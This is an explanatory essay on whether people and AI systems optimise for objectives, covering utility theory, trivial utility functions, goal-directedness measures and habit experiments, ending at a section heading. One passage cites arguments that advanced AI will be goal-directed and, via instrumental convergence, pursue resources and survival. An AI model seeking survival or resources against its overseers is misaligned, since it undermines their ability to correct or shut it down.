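# Do people and AI systems optimise for anything? Habits, utility functions and power-seeking

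## What it means to say that someone optimises for an objective

Economists, philosophers and AI researchers often describe people and machines as optimisers, meaning that they act as they do because it serves some objective better than the alternatives would. For example, a commuter might take the motorway to the office every working day, though a back road would also get her there. The obvious objective is a quick journey, but she might equally be trying to reduce stress, petrol use or the risk of arriving late. She may have compared the two roads once, years ago, and not thought about them since. Or she may never have compared them, and simply learned the route from a colleague who gave her a lift in her first week.

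### Utility functions and where the numbers come from

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that higher numbers go with preferred outcomes. If the commuter cares only about time, minus the number of minutes on the road will do: a 20-minute drive scores −20 and a 30-minute drive −30. She cannot know the traffic in advance, however, so each route offers her a gamble. The usual way to score a gamble is by its expected utility: multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, and add up the results. Suppose, with invented figures, that the motorway takes 20 minutes when clear and 60 when jammed, while the back road always takes 30. If the probability of a jam is p, the expected utility of the motorway is

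−20(1 − p) − 60p = −20 − 40p

against −30 for the back road. The motorway comes out ahead as long as p is below one quarter. With a jam one day in ten it scores −24.

Optimising means selecting actions because they score higher than the alternatives on some objective, and changing them when the scores change. Suppose roadworks raise the chance of a jam on the motorway to one half, which lowers its score to −40. A commuter who optimises for time will move to the back road once she hears about the roadworks. If she hears about them and stays on the motorway, either she has some other objective or she is not choosing her route because of its score.

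Minutes are a convenient unit, but nothing guarantees that her preferences follow them. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive utilities from the preferences themselves. Their theorem concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability attached to each. In its usual modern form it rests on four axioms:

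- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good, for that agent, as getting B for certain.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does so after someone mixes the same chance of a third outcome into both.

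If an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has higher expected utility. The converse also holds. The function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

We can derive the commuter's utilities by giving the 20-minute drive a utility of 1 and the 60-minute drive a utility of 0. By continuity, some gamble between these two is just as good to her as a certain 30 minutes. If that gamble has a 90% chance of the short drive, the 30-minute drive has a utility of 0.9. She is then indifferent between the roads when the motorway is jammed one day in ten, and she prefers the back road if jams are more frequent. If she cared only about her average driving time, the 30-minute drive would have a utility of 0.75, and she would prefer the back road only if jams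 came more often than one day in four.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern supply a representation of preferences, not an account of what causes action. The commuter's utilities are derived from her preferences between gambles, so citing them as the reason for those preferences would be circular. She could also satisfy every axiom without ever having computed an expected value. *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, quotes a similar objection from van Gelder in 1995 that theories in this family leave out the motivations that give an outcome its utility, treat utilities as static, and have no serious account of deliberation.

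For contrast, the essay summarises decision field theory, a model of the decision process that Busemeyer and Townsend proposed in 1993. The decision maker's attention shifts between possible consequences, such as a clear motorway or a jam. Each moment of attention adds weight to one option, and the person acts when the weight behind an option crosses a threshold. Past experience can give the usual option some initial weight, so hurried choices, which have a low threshold, tend to favour the status quo. Classical expected utility is the special case without the shifting attention and the other refinements. The essay presents the theory as a more realistic picture but does not claim that it is accurate. Even so, the theory shows that the axioms don't specify how people reach their choices, since two people with the same utilities could use quite different processes.

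### Describing, causing and representing

Someone who calls an agent an optimiser may mean that its behaviour can be described as maximising some objective, that it behaves as it does because it is pursuing that objective, or that it represents the objective internally. People who argue about whether humans optimise often switch between these meanings.

The descriptive claim is the weakest. It requires only that the behaviour maximises some function. If any function is allowed, this is true of everything, because a function can assign 1 to whatever the agent does and 0 to everything else. The claim in *Nope. Humans do have utility functions* that any computable agent has a utility function is of this weak kind.

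The causal claim is much stronger. It means that the commuter takes the motorway because she expects it to get her to work and values getting there. Her drive is then a goal-directed action, one that depends on what the agent expects it to achieve and how much they now value that result. The claim also implies that her driving should change if the office moves, she loses the job or the motorway closes, even if nobody has yet observed her in those situations.

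The representational claim is about an agent's internal workings. A satellite navigation program with a "shortest time" setting stores its objective where an engineer could point to it. People may not have an objective stored so explicitly. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* says that an agent will usually count as goal-directed if it searches over actions and takes the one that does best on some measure of goodness. It adds that an agent can be goal-directed without such a search, and gives humans as the example. The search is not quite sufficient either. The essay mentions an agent that selects actions beginning with the letter "A", which applies an explicit criterion to every option but does not work to bring about any state of the world.

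### The blue-minimising robot

Scott Alexander's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) uses a thought experiment to show the difference between describing behaviour and identifying its cause. The robot carries a camera and a laser on a turret. At each step it rolls forward, sweeps the camera across the scene and averages the colour values of the pixels. When the blue component passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires at the place where the blue appeared, and moves on. Anyone watching would assume the machine was ridding the world of blue objects, and could use that assumption to predict its behaviour quite well in ordinary surroundings.

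The prediction fails when the surroundings change. Alexander puts the robot in a room where a grey projector creates a hologram of a blue object. The robot fires through the hologram and ignores the projector, however often it enters the room. Then he fits a colour-inverting lens over the camera. The robot does nothing to prevent this, and afterwards it shoots at yellow things. Finally he adds a side module with human-level intelligence, which understands holograms and lenses. The robot keeps shooting as before, because the code that fires the laser doesn't use the module's knowledge. Alexander concludes that the robot "is a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer".

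One could try to save the utility function by saying that the robot minimises whatever its current visual system registers as blue, except holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve. Each amendment accounts for the latest failure but doesn't help with the next one. The robot's builders may well have had a goal, such as attacking terrorists in blue uniforms, but he thinks that attributing their goal to the robot confuses different levels.

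The hologram test alone cannot show that a robot has no objective. In the discussion under the post, Wei Dai described a second robot that behaves in the same way but does pursue something. It models the world as a flat grid of coloured cells, always predicts that a blue cell will change colour when shot, and assigns negative utility to blue cells. This robot also shoots uselessly at the hologram, but it does so because its model of the world is wrong. To tell the two robots apart, an observer would have to look inside them, or correct the mistaken belief and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. The side module in Alexander's story provides the second kind of test, though it is debatable whether a module with no connection to the laser is part of the same agent.

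Thermostats are a harder case. A thermostat does not optimise in the sense defined above, because it does not compare alternatives. It switches the heating on below one temperature and off above it, a program no more complex than the robot's. Yet in a real room it holds the temperature steady despite cold nights and open windows, which looks a good deal like pursuing an objective. If someone puts a candle beside the sensor, the room goes cold while the sensor stays warm, so the thermostat controls the temperature at the sensor. Whether to call that a goal is partly a choice of words.

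### Organisms as executers of adaptations

Evolutionary psychologists draw a parallel distinction. Tooby and Cosmides (1995) write in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture* that individual organisms are "best thought of as adaptation-executers rather than as fitness-maximizers", where fitness means, roughly, success in leaving descendants. They argue that natural selection cannot tailor one animal's behaviour to a particular situation and can only preserve dispositions that worked, on the whole, for its ancestors. LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors* illustrates the point with taste buds. If taste served fitness directly, people whose diet had too many calories and too few micronutrients would start to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. They do not, because human taste is an adaptation to an environment with a different food supply.

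One objection, which also applies to Alexander's robot, is that executing instructions and maximising are not opposites. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, only executed instructions, but those instructions were to search for the move with the best expected position. Every machine and every brain executes something, so it is more useful to ask whether what it executes includes a comparison of outcomes, as in Deep Blue, or only a link from cue to response, as in the robot.

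The claim about fitness is also narrower than people sometimes think. The commuter does not maximise her number of descendants, but she may still minimise her time on the road, because an organism could execute an adaptation for planning.

### Goals or tendencies

In an early exchange on LessWrong, one participant argued that modelling humans as goal-directed decision makers with a few biases added is useful only at a very coarse level of precision. Nearly everything people do repeats from day to day, he said, so anyone who wants to predict them should describe their tendencies rather than their goals. His example was someone who smells cooking and heads for the kitchen. One explanation is that a circuit responds to food smells when the person is hungry. Another is that the person has ranked possible states of the world by a utility function with a large term for food. He thought the first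 explanation was plainly better and saw no reason to force most behaviour into the utility-function model.

*The eureka fallacy of optimization* (2025) quotes Jon Elster, a leading theorist of rational choice, as saying that "many actions are performed out of habit, tradition, custom or duty". In *Humans are not automatically strategic*, Anna Salamon writes that people mostly act from habit, impulse or convenience, or remember a goal and do something that feels associated with it. She says they don't systematically choose the actions that would best achieve the goals they claim, "or … any other goals". Neither Elster nor Salamon denies that people have goals.

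The first reply to the strong thesis was that people clearly plan some of the time. The same person who smells the cooking may shut the door or go for a walk because he doesn't want to be fat next year. The critic added that he had lost weight by arranging his surroundings to avoid temptation, which a circuit for food smells does not explain. The defender of tendencies agreed that such things happen but called them exceptional. He suggested that a person might make one properly optimised decision on a good day, while tendencies settle thousands of others. Neither man had measured anything, and finding out how common habits are requires experiments and diaries.

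Counting decisions may not be the right measure. The commuter might drive to work several hundred times a year without thinking about it, yet all of those drives result from one deliberate choice of a job and a place to live. Her habit is then a very good guide to tomorrow morning's route, while her goals predict what she will do if the firm relocates.

In the same exchange, the defender of tendencies made a common but bad argument. He said that if people really maximised a utility function, each of them would give everything they could spare to the single best charity. His critic answered that this counts against only one possible utility function. A donor who also wants to show others what she cares about, or to feel good when pandas or famines are in the news, has reason to split the money. The defender conceded that he had not shown that people lack utility functions. He settled on the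 more moderate claim that utility models work well in many local areas of life, with different utilities in different areas and no single function behind them all. This partial-optimiser position is easier to defend than his original thesis.

Whether people are optimising or acting out of habit matters to anyone trying to learn what they value by watching them. A revealed preference is a preference inferred from what an agent chooses when other options were available. If the commuter takes the motorway because it is faster, her driving is evidence about how she values time. If she takes it out of habit, an observer who infers that she likes motorways makes the same mistake as the people who thought the robot hated blue, and a system built to serve her inferred preferences would serve the wrong ones. The same uncertainty affects predictions about AI. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply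 a force for goal-directed behavior*, sets out an argument that advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed, consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely, and defends it against critics such as Rohin Shah. Such a system would look for new means when the old ones stopped working, whereas Alexander's robot would keep firing at the hologram. Instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival, applies most directly to systems of this kind.

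## Ruling out utility functions that fit any behaviour

A utility function that rewards an agent for whatever it does fits a robot that constantly twitches as well as it fits the commuter. Saying that someone has a utility function therefore means very little unless we exclude functions of this kind.

### The trivial utility function

Daniel Dewey set out the construction in an early version of a paper on artificial agents that learn what to value. He takes an agent A, which chooses each action based on everything it has done and observed so far, and defines a utility function over whole histories. A history scores 1 if every action in it is the one A would have taken at that point, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises this function behaves exactly as A does. Since A can be any agent, Dewey concludes that we can rewrite any agent as a utility maximiser.

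Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, scores each step separately:

U(h, a) = 1 if the agent would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise.

The agent collects 1 at every step, and no other behaviour can collect more. Suppose the commuter takes the motorway five days a week. Shah's function gives her week a score of 5, and would give 4 to a week with one detour by the back road. Dewey's function gives the same two weeks 1 and 0. Her actual week gets the highest possible score on both functions, and so would a week on the back road if she drove that way instead.

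The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not rule out utility functions that fit any behaviour. Most of the axioms concern lotteries, and Shah's set-up has none because each action leads to one certain history. The only remaining requirement is a transitive ordering, which we can meet by ranking the history the agent chose above those it did not.

Even behaviour that looks inconsistent can be described as maximising expected utility. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Adam Bales, 2023) describes an agent that starts with an apple, pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It seems to prefer carrots to bananas, bananas to apples and apples to carrots, which violates transitivity. (Money-pump arguments, which try to show that inconsistent preferences are costly, rely on trades like these.) But if we include the time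 in each outcome, the agent prefers a banana at time 1 to an apple at time 1, a carrot at time 2 to a banana at time 2, and an apple at time 3 to a carrot at time 3. These preferences contain no cycle, so the agent still counts as an expected-utility maximiser.

A critic on LessWrong called Dewey's construction the Texas Sharpshooter utility function, after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes. The agent doesn't use the function to choose its actions, and nobody can calculate it until the agent has acted, so it can't be used for prediction. A defender replied that for any computable agent one can build a maximiser that acts the same way in the same surroundings. The critic answered that such a machine would have to contain a copy of the agent. It would run the copy, assign the copy's action a utility of 1 and then perform that action, so the utility would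 play no part in choosing the action. The defender is right that a maximising description always exists, but it doesn't help anyone predict what the agent will do next.

Suppose an agent faces 30 situations with two possible actions in each. It can behave in 2³⁰ ways, about a billion, and writing down any one of them takes 30 binary digits. The trivial function needs the same 30 digits, because it has to mark one action in every situation. Suppose we allow only utility functions that can be specified in 10 binary digits. There are at most 1,024 of these. If each has a single best action in every situation, together they fit at most 1,024 of the billion behaviours, or about one in a million. An agent whose behaviour had nothing to do with these functions would therefore be very unlikely to fit any of them.

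### Conditions that give the claim content

Bales concludes that an expected-utility model is informative only if we restrict which utility functions it can use. He adds that we must also restrict the probabilities. Otherwise, a commuter who sits in a jam every morning could count as perfectly minimising driving time while always expecting a clear road. Some people hoped to predict the behaviour of advanced AI systems just by assuming that they maximise expected utility. Given these restrictions, they also need to know something about the systems' utilities beforehand.

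The most useful restriction is to fix what counts as an outcome before looking at the behaviour. If the outcomes are places and arrival times, nobody can explain the twitching robot by saying that it values twitches. If they are foods, regardless of when they are eaten, Bales's trader is inconsistent again. But perhaps the trader wanted a banana at ten o'clock and a carrot at noon, in which case we would be wrong to call those choices inconsistent. Shah considers restricting utility functions to snapshots of the world at a given time, but objects that snapshots leave out things we care about. Someone who wants to win at chess without cheating cares how the final position came about. So an observer has to judge which distinctions could matter to the agent, and can't do that from the behaviour alone.

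A utility function should also be simpler than the behaviour it explains. This excludes the trivial function when behaviour is varied, but not when the agent is a robot that only twitches, since "1 for twitching" is already about as simple as possible. Laurent Orseau and colleagues built a preference for simplicity into a test, which Xu and Rivera (2024) summarise in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. The test gives the probability that a system is well described as an "agent", which has a goal, and not as a "device". It starts with higher probabilities for simpler utility functions and updates them on the observed behaviour. However, simplicity depends on the language used to describe the function. "Minutes on the road" is short only in a language that has a word for minutes. We also don't know that real values are simple. Bales suggests that advanced AI systems might have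 simple utility functions because these are easier to compute with, but he offers this as a possibility to explore. A strict penalty on complexity could also wrongly imply that a person with many untidy concerns has no goals.

A more direct check is to test the function on choices that weren't used to fit it. An observer could fit a utility function to the commuter's first three months of driving, then use it unchanged to predict the fourth. The trivial function fails this test because it has no entries for situations the observer hasn't seen. The observer has to decide arbitrarily how new the choices must be and what the predictions must beat. If Thursday is much like Wednesday, the rule "she will do what she did yesterday" may predict better than any utility function, so the function needs to be compared with more than a coin toss.

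The most demanding test is to change the situation so that the old action no longer serves the supposed goal. Xu and Rivera treat adapting to new circumstances as a core feature of goal-directedness. The blue-minimising robot fails this test because it keeps firing at a hologram, and so would a commuter who drove to a closed motorway every morning. Either failure could come from a mistaken belief rather than the lack of a goal, as Wei Dai's version of the robot showed. No agent adapts to everything, so the observer must decide which changes make a fair test and how many failures to allow.

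*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a result showing that behavioural experiments can identify an agent's goal if the experimenter can observe everything and design the environments, and if the agent maximises its utility perfectly and generalises perfectly to new settings. The paper casts doubt on whether these assumptions hold for agents built from language models. Under weaker assumptions, several quite different utility functions can fit the same behaviour.

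### The intentional stance

All four conditions concern how well a goal accounts for behaviour, and on one influential view that is all there is to having a goal. In *True Believers*, Daniel Dennett (1981) described a way of predicting a system's behaviour that he called the intentional stance. We treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. If this works well, the system has beliefs and desires in the only sense Dennett thinks we need. We could also predict its behaviour from its physics or its design, but for a person or a chess program that may take too much work to be practical.

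Dennett thought that attributing desires to something doesn't always help us predict its behaviour. For example, saying that a lectern wants to stay where it is adds nothing to the predictions we can already make. In a passage that Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes, he compares an Earthling who predicts people from their beliefs and desires with a Martian who traces every physical path. The Earthling's prediction comes true even though those paths branch, and Dennett infers that there are patterns in human affairs that we can identify only by talking about beliefs and desires.

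In *The Intentional Stance* (2014), a philosophy blogger objects that if being an intentional system is nothing more than being successfully treated as one, Dennett cannot also claim that there are objective constraints on when that treatment is justified. The definition and the constraints do not obviously conflict, because whether a hypothesis predicts better than its rivals is a matter of fact, even if somebody has to put the hypothesis forward.

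The realist objection is harder to answer. Realists hold that a goal is an internal state that causes action, so a system without such a state has no goal, however well a goal predicts its behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, associate this view with philosophical accounts on which an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions are its reasons and cause what it does. On Dennett's account, a reason is instead the best explanation somebody could give. A machine could store the commuter's response to every possible combination of traffic, weather and roadworks. The intentional stance would predict the machine's behaviour as well as hers, even though the machine only looks up stored responses.

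Such a machine would be hard to build. If her choice of road depended on 100 yes-or-no facts, the table would need 2¹⁰⁰ entries, which is more than 10³⁰. Anything that copes with that many circumstances must be working out its responses somehow. Behaviour across a wide range of circumstances is therefore fairly good evidence about internal causes, while behaviour on the same road in the same weather is poor evidence.

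Identifying a system's goal by looking inside it is also difficult. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, and then trained other classifiers, or probes, to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that systems can realise the same goal in too many ways for a probe to recognise it. This is weak evidence, because sorting points into two groups is a very modest goal and, as they acknowledge, the probes themselves may be at fault. They also raise a problem that better probes would not solve, which is that a system's goal may depend partly on its surroundings. For example, a mouse might search for something yellow without representing it as cheese, even though cheese is what it finds.

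### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies Dennett's idea. Its measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, is high for a given utility function if we can predict an agent's behaviour much better than chance by assuming that the agent is optimising that function.

In the simplest example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row, and cheese is equally likely to be to its left or right. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and moves one way or the other. The candidate utility function gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

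The hypothesis has to allow for mice of different competence, since an agent can pursue a goal without being perfect at it. For every average utility that a mouse could achieve, MacDermott and colleagues therefore take the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that achieves it while being otherwise as random as possible. Entropy is a measure of randomness, hence the name. In a single choice, these softly optimal policies have the form

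π_β(a | s) = exp(β × expected utility of a in s) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all available actions,

where s is the situation, a is an action and β is a number that says how strongly utility affects the choice. When β is 0 the mouse moves at random. As β grows it chooses the better action more and more reliably, and when β is negative it tends to choose the worse one. With utilities of +1 and −1, the probability of moving towards the cheese is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2β)).

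The next step is to find the β whose policy best predicts what the mouse does, and to compare its predictions with a uniform guess that gives every action the same probability. Predictions earn the logarithm of the probability that they gave to the action taken. With n actions available, the formula for one decision is

MEG_U(π) = the maximum over β of E_π[log π_β(a | s) − log(1/n)],

where π is the mouse's actual policy and E_π is the average over the situations and actions that it produces. When there are several decisions, the differences are added up and the soft policies take account of later utility as well. Using logarithms to base 2 gives the score in bits.

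If a mouse reaches the cheese 80% of the time, the best soft policy also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8, which requires β = ln 2, or about 0.69. That policy's average log probability is 0.8 log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about −0.72. The uniform guess gets −1, so the mouse scores about 0.28 bits.

| How often the mouse reaches the cheese | Best β | Average log₂ probability | Score in bits |
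|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | infinite | 0 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.69 | −0.72 | 0.28 |
| 50%, moving at random | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0% | minus infinity | 0 | 1 |

The mouse in the last row always avoids the cheese, but it scores as high as one that always finds it, because its record is just as unlikely to happen by chance. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give such a mouse a negative score, but they keep the unsigned version for simplicity.

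Doubling all the utilities doesn't change the score, because halving β then gives the same policy. But the score depends on the size of the problem. A single choice between two actions can yield at most 1 bit, and ten such choices can yield up to 10, so it is better to read the score as an amount of evidence than as a strength of desire.

Often nobody knows which utility function to test, but one can score every function in some class and take the highest score. If the class contains all utility functions of whether the mouse gets the cheese, only three need checking: one that favours cheese, one that favours its absence and one that is indifferent. But if the class includes functions of the mouse's own movements, it again contains the trivial utility function, and every deterministic policy receives the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by not letting utility depend on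 the actions, which is a version of fixing the outcomes in advance. For the same reason, they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

They tried both versions in a small grid world where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. As they made the agent's moves more random, both scores fell towards zero. They then enlarged the goal region from one square to four. The score for the true utility function dropped, because reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The score for an unknown utility function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares and so seemed to be pursuing those in particular, which made the best-scoring function narrower than the true one.

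Xu and Rivera propose a rival measure that doesn't start from a particular goal. They draw random reward functions, which are utility functions that assign a number to each state or step, and find nearly optimal policies for them. An observed policy counts as goal-directed if it is more likely to come from this pool than from a pool of random policies. In toy environments with ten states, the most informative feature was whether a policy chose actions that left the agent where it was. The more goal-directed policies did this less often. This makes sense for many goals, but an agent whose goal was to stay put would appear to have no goal.

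### What the score leaves open

Rajcic and Søgaard deny that any such score measures goal-directedness objectively, and think it shows only how well a formal model fits a system. *The Veto Variable* (2026) presents the same relativity as an advantage, because the measure makes the interpretation explicit and ties it to candidate objectives. A relative measure need not be a matter of opinion, since speed is relative to a frame of reference, but there is no agreed list of candidate objectives for measuring goals.

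One of Rajcic and Søgaard's objections is that in a maze with no cheese, where wandering at random is as good a strategy as any other, we cannot distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that isn't. The formula gives both mice zero, because no action affects the utility and every soft policy is therefore the same as the uniform guess. The zero is misleading only if we take it to mean that the mouse has no goal. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence in the chosen variables need not mean a lack of goal-directedness.

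Their objection about the grain of goals is more serious. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, something yellow or relief from hunger. As long as these go together, each predicts its movements equally well. An experimenter can separate any two, for example by offering a yellow block of wax, but there will always be other candidates. MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if an agent's actions affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, the agent scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the outcome. If someone can affect next week's outcome only through what happens tomorrow, she will therefore score at least as high for tomorrow's state, and we can't tell from the score which of the two she values for its own sake.

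The measure also can't distinguish a habit from a plan if the surroundings never change. Suppose the experimenter always puts the cheese on the right. One mouse follows the smell, while another has learned to turn right whatever it smells. Both reach the cheese every time and score 1 bit. Then the experimenter starts tossing a coin to decide where the cheese goes. The mouse that follows the smell still scores 1 bit, but the other finds the cheese only half the time and scores 0.

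The score depends on how she moves the cheese. If she had switched it permanently to the left, the habitual mouse would have missed it every time and scored 1 bit again, this time as a perfect avoider of cheese. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that the score depends on the situations an agent meets. They suggest that interventions could separate goals that still predict behaviour after a change from goals that only fitted it beforehand, but they leave this to future work. An experimenter can also leave the cheese in place and change how much the mouse wants it, for instance by letting the mouse eat its fill first. Psychologists have used this method to try to tell habits from goal-directed actions.

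## Telling habits from goal-directed actions

Feeding a mouse before testing it is a form of outcome devaluation, the standard laboratory test for habits. A habit is an action that a familiar cue triggers through a learned link, regardless of the result's current value. Making the result worthless should therefore not change a habit, but it should make a goal-directed action less frequent, because the agent no longer expects the action to bring anything it wants.

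### The outcome devaluation test

The experimenter first trains an animal to do something for a reward, such as pressing a lever for food pellets. Then, away from the lever, she makes the pellets worthless to the animal, either by letting it eat as many as it likes or by making it ill after it eats them. Finally, she returns the animal to the lever, which no longer delivers pellets, and counts the presses. If pellets still arrived, even an animal acting purely from habit might press, taste a pellet it now dislikes and learn to stop. Without them, the animal will press less only if it remembers that the lever produces pellets and knows that it no longer wants them.

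Adams and Dickinson reported the first experiments of this kind in 1981, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for sucrose pellets, then paired the pellets with injections of lithium chloride, which causes nausea. After several pairings, these rats ate fewer pellets than a comparison group that had received the pellets and injections at separate times. Rats with moderate training also pressed the lever less after the pellets had been paired with nausea, so their pressing was at least partly goal-directed.

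Dickinson and his colleagues later varied the amount of training. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) explains that rats with extensive training keep pressing a lever for food they no longer want. The usual explanation is that a goal-directed system controls the pressing at first, but each rewarded press strengthens a link between the surroundings and the action until the link can produce the press by itself. Damage to different parts of a rat's brain can disrupt one kind of control and spare the other, which supports the idea of two systems.

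David Neal and colleagues ran the test in a cinema, using stale popcorn as the devalued food. People who reported a strong habit of eating popcorn at the cinema tended to eat the stale popcorn there. In a meeting room, the strength of their cinema habit did not predict how much they ate. If they had simply liked popcorn more than others did, they would probably have eaten more in both places, so the cinema itself seems to have acted as the cue. However, participants reported their own habit strength and were not randomly assigned to acquire the habit.

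### Attempts to train habits into people

If repetition turns goal-directed actions into habits, making people repeat an action often enough should produce a habit in the laboratory. By 2018 only one published experiment had done this. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had 31 people press keys for two kinds of snack. About half trained for one day and the rest for three. Each person then ate one of the snacks until it was no longer appealing. Afterwards, the three-day group cut back less on pressing for that snack than the one-day group did.

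De Wit and colleagues tried five times to get a result like this and failed each time. The last two experiments in the table closely copied Tricomi's, but without the scanner.

| Task | People | Shorter training | Longer training | How the outcome lost its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a pedal to avoid a shock | 74 | 2 trials per signal | 33 trials per signal | Experimenters disconnected one electrode |
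| Press a pedal to avoid a loud noise | 72 | 4 trials per signal | 48 or 96 trials per signal | Experimenters removed one earpiece |
| Press a key to win coins | 43 | 32 trials per signal | 160 trials per signal | A "stock market crash" made some coins cost points |
| Press a key for M&Ms or Fritos | 64 | About 1,900 presses in a day | About 8,600 presses over three days | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |
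| Press a key for M&Ms or popcorn | 51 | About 2,100 presses in a day | About 11,400 presses over three days | People ate one snack until they wanted no more |

In the shock experiment, people responded 74% less on average for the disconnected wrist and 2% less for the wrist that was still connected. Those with 33 trials of practice were not reliably worse at adjusting their responses than those with two. In the noise experiment, there was a hint of a training effect in one comparison, between the groups with 4 and 48 trials, but the group with 96 trials did not differ from either.

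The snack experiments allow a more direct comparison. In the Fritos experiment, we can subtract the change in pressing for the snack people had eaten too much of from the change for the snack they still wanted. The difference was 0.66 presses per second after one day of training and 0.84 after three, whereas habit formation should have made it smaller. In the popcorn version, the differences were 1.41 and 1.39. In both snack experiments and the coin game, the data were about four times as likely under a model in which training length did not change the effect of devaluation as under one in which it did.

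Four laboratories repeated Tricomi's procedure with more than 300 people, after registering their analysis in advance. In *Determining the effects of training duration on the behavioral expression* (2022), Pool, Gera and colleagues report that the amount of training again had no significant effect. When they combined their data with the earlier studies, devaluation changed behaviour by 0.54 standardised units after moderate training and 0.41 after extensive training, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Another analysis suggested that people who felt little stress did become more habitual with practice, while highly stressed people were habitual from the start. This might explain why the earlier studies disagreed, but Pool and colleagues found the pattern by exploring the data, so it needs a separate test.

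These failures do not show that people lack habits, because in all five of de Wit's experiments people kept responding to some extent for things they no longer wanted. Three days may be too short to develop a habit. De Wit and colleagues cite a diary study in which a new habit took 66 days to form on average, with a range of 18 to 254 days. Other features of the experiments could have kept people attentive to outcomes. In the snack experiments, for example, participants were told every day that they could stop pressing if they did not want any more.

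A deeper problem is that the test measures habit only as a lack of goal-directed control. Someone who keeps pressing may have a strong habit, or an ordinary habit that they are poor at overriding. De Wit and colleagues think people with obsessive-compulsive disorder may do badly on these tests because their goal-directed control is weak, not because their habits are strong.

Someone who persists in a behaviour may also have a goal that the experimenter has not thought of. *Kicking the habit* (2018) reports that participants in some earlier experiments knew enough about the outcomes that this knowledge could have guided their seemingly habitual choices. *Reasons to Remain Critical About the Literature on Habits*, a commentary on a review by Wendy Wood and others, similarly objects that the review dismisses goal-directed explanations of habitual behaviour too easily. For example, someone might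 eat stale popcorn to have something to do with her hands during the film. This explanation is testable, since it implies that she would eat less if she had some knitting with her. If we allowed such explanations without limit, however, we would be back to the utility function that fits any behaviour.

### Stored values and calculated consequences

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which systems learn from rewards, offers a more precise account of the two kinds of control. A model-free system stores a value for each action and chooses the action with the highest value. After each attempt it adjusts the value by a fraction of the surprise:

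new value = old value + α × (reward received − old value)

Here α is a learning rate between 0 and 1. The system keeps no record of why an action has a high value. A model-based system instead keeps a model of what each action leads to, and uses it to work out the expected utility of each action when it has to choose. A change in the probabilities or the utilities therefore affects its very next choice.

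The commuter's drive to work takes 24 minutes on average by the motorway and 30 by the back road. Suppose a bypass opens that always gets her there in 15 minutes, and she hears about it on the radio at breakfast. If her choice of road is model-based, she adds the bypass to her model, compares −15 with −24, and takes the bypass that morning.

If her choice is model-free, the news makes no difference, because only driving changes the stored values. Suppose an unfamiliar road starts with a value of −30 and her learning rate is 0.2. She keeps taking the motorway until something, such as a police diversion, sends her down the bypass. That trip raises the bypass's value to −30 + 0.2 × 15 = −27, still below the motorway's −24. A second trip raises it to −24.6 and a third to about −22.7, so she has to be diverted three times before she chooses the bypass herself.

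A habit in the strict psychological sense is simpler still, because it only links a cue to a response, with no stored value to compare. She turns onto the motorway at the junction because she has always turned there.

The bypass changes which action is best, but her day off is closer to the rats' test because she then has no reason to go to the office. If she sets out for the shops on a Saturday and finds herself on the motorway to work, she has made a slip that neither her beliefs nor her desires explain. A single weekday trip on the motorway after the bypass opens is much weaker evidence of habit, because she may not have heard the news or may doubt that the new road is as quick as the radio said. De Wit and colleagues addressed the same problem by asking people in the shock experiment whether they had believed that the disconnected side was safe. Their average confidence was about 85 on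 a scale from 0 to 100.

The evidence supports identifying goal-directed action with model-based control, but not identifying habits with model-free control. Researchers can estimate how much a person uses each method with a two-step decision task. Each first choice usually leads to one situation and occasionally to another, and in either situation a second choice may win a reward. When a reward follows an unusual transition, a model-free learner tends to repeat the first choice because it preceded a reward. A model-based learner tends to switch, because the other option is more likely to lead back to the situation where the reward was. De Wit and colleagues describe two studies in which people who relied more on model-based learning adjusted better to devaluation, while model-free scores were unrelated to performance on the devaluation test. Either model-free learning is a poor description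 of human habits, or the devaluation test is bad at detecting them.

### How common habits are

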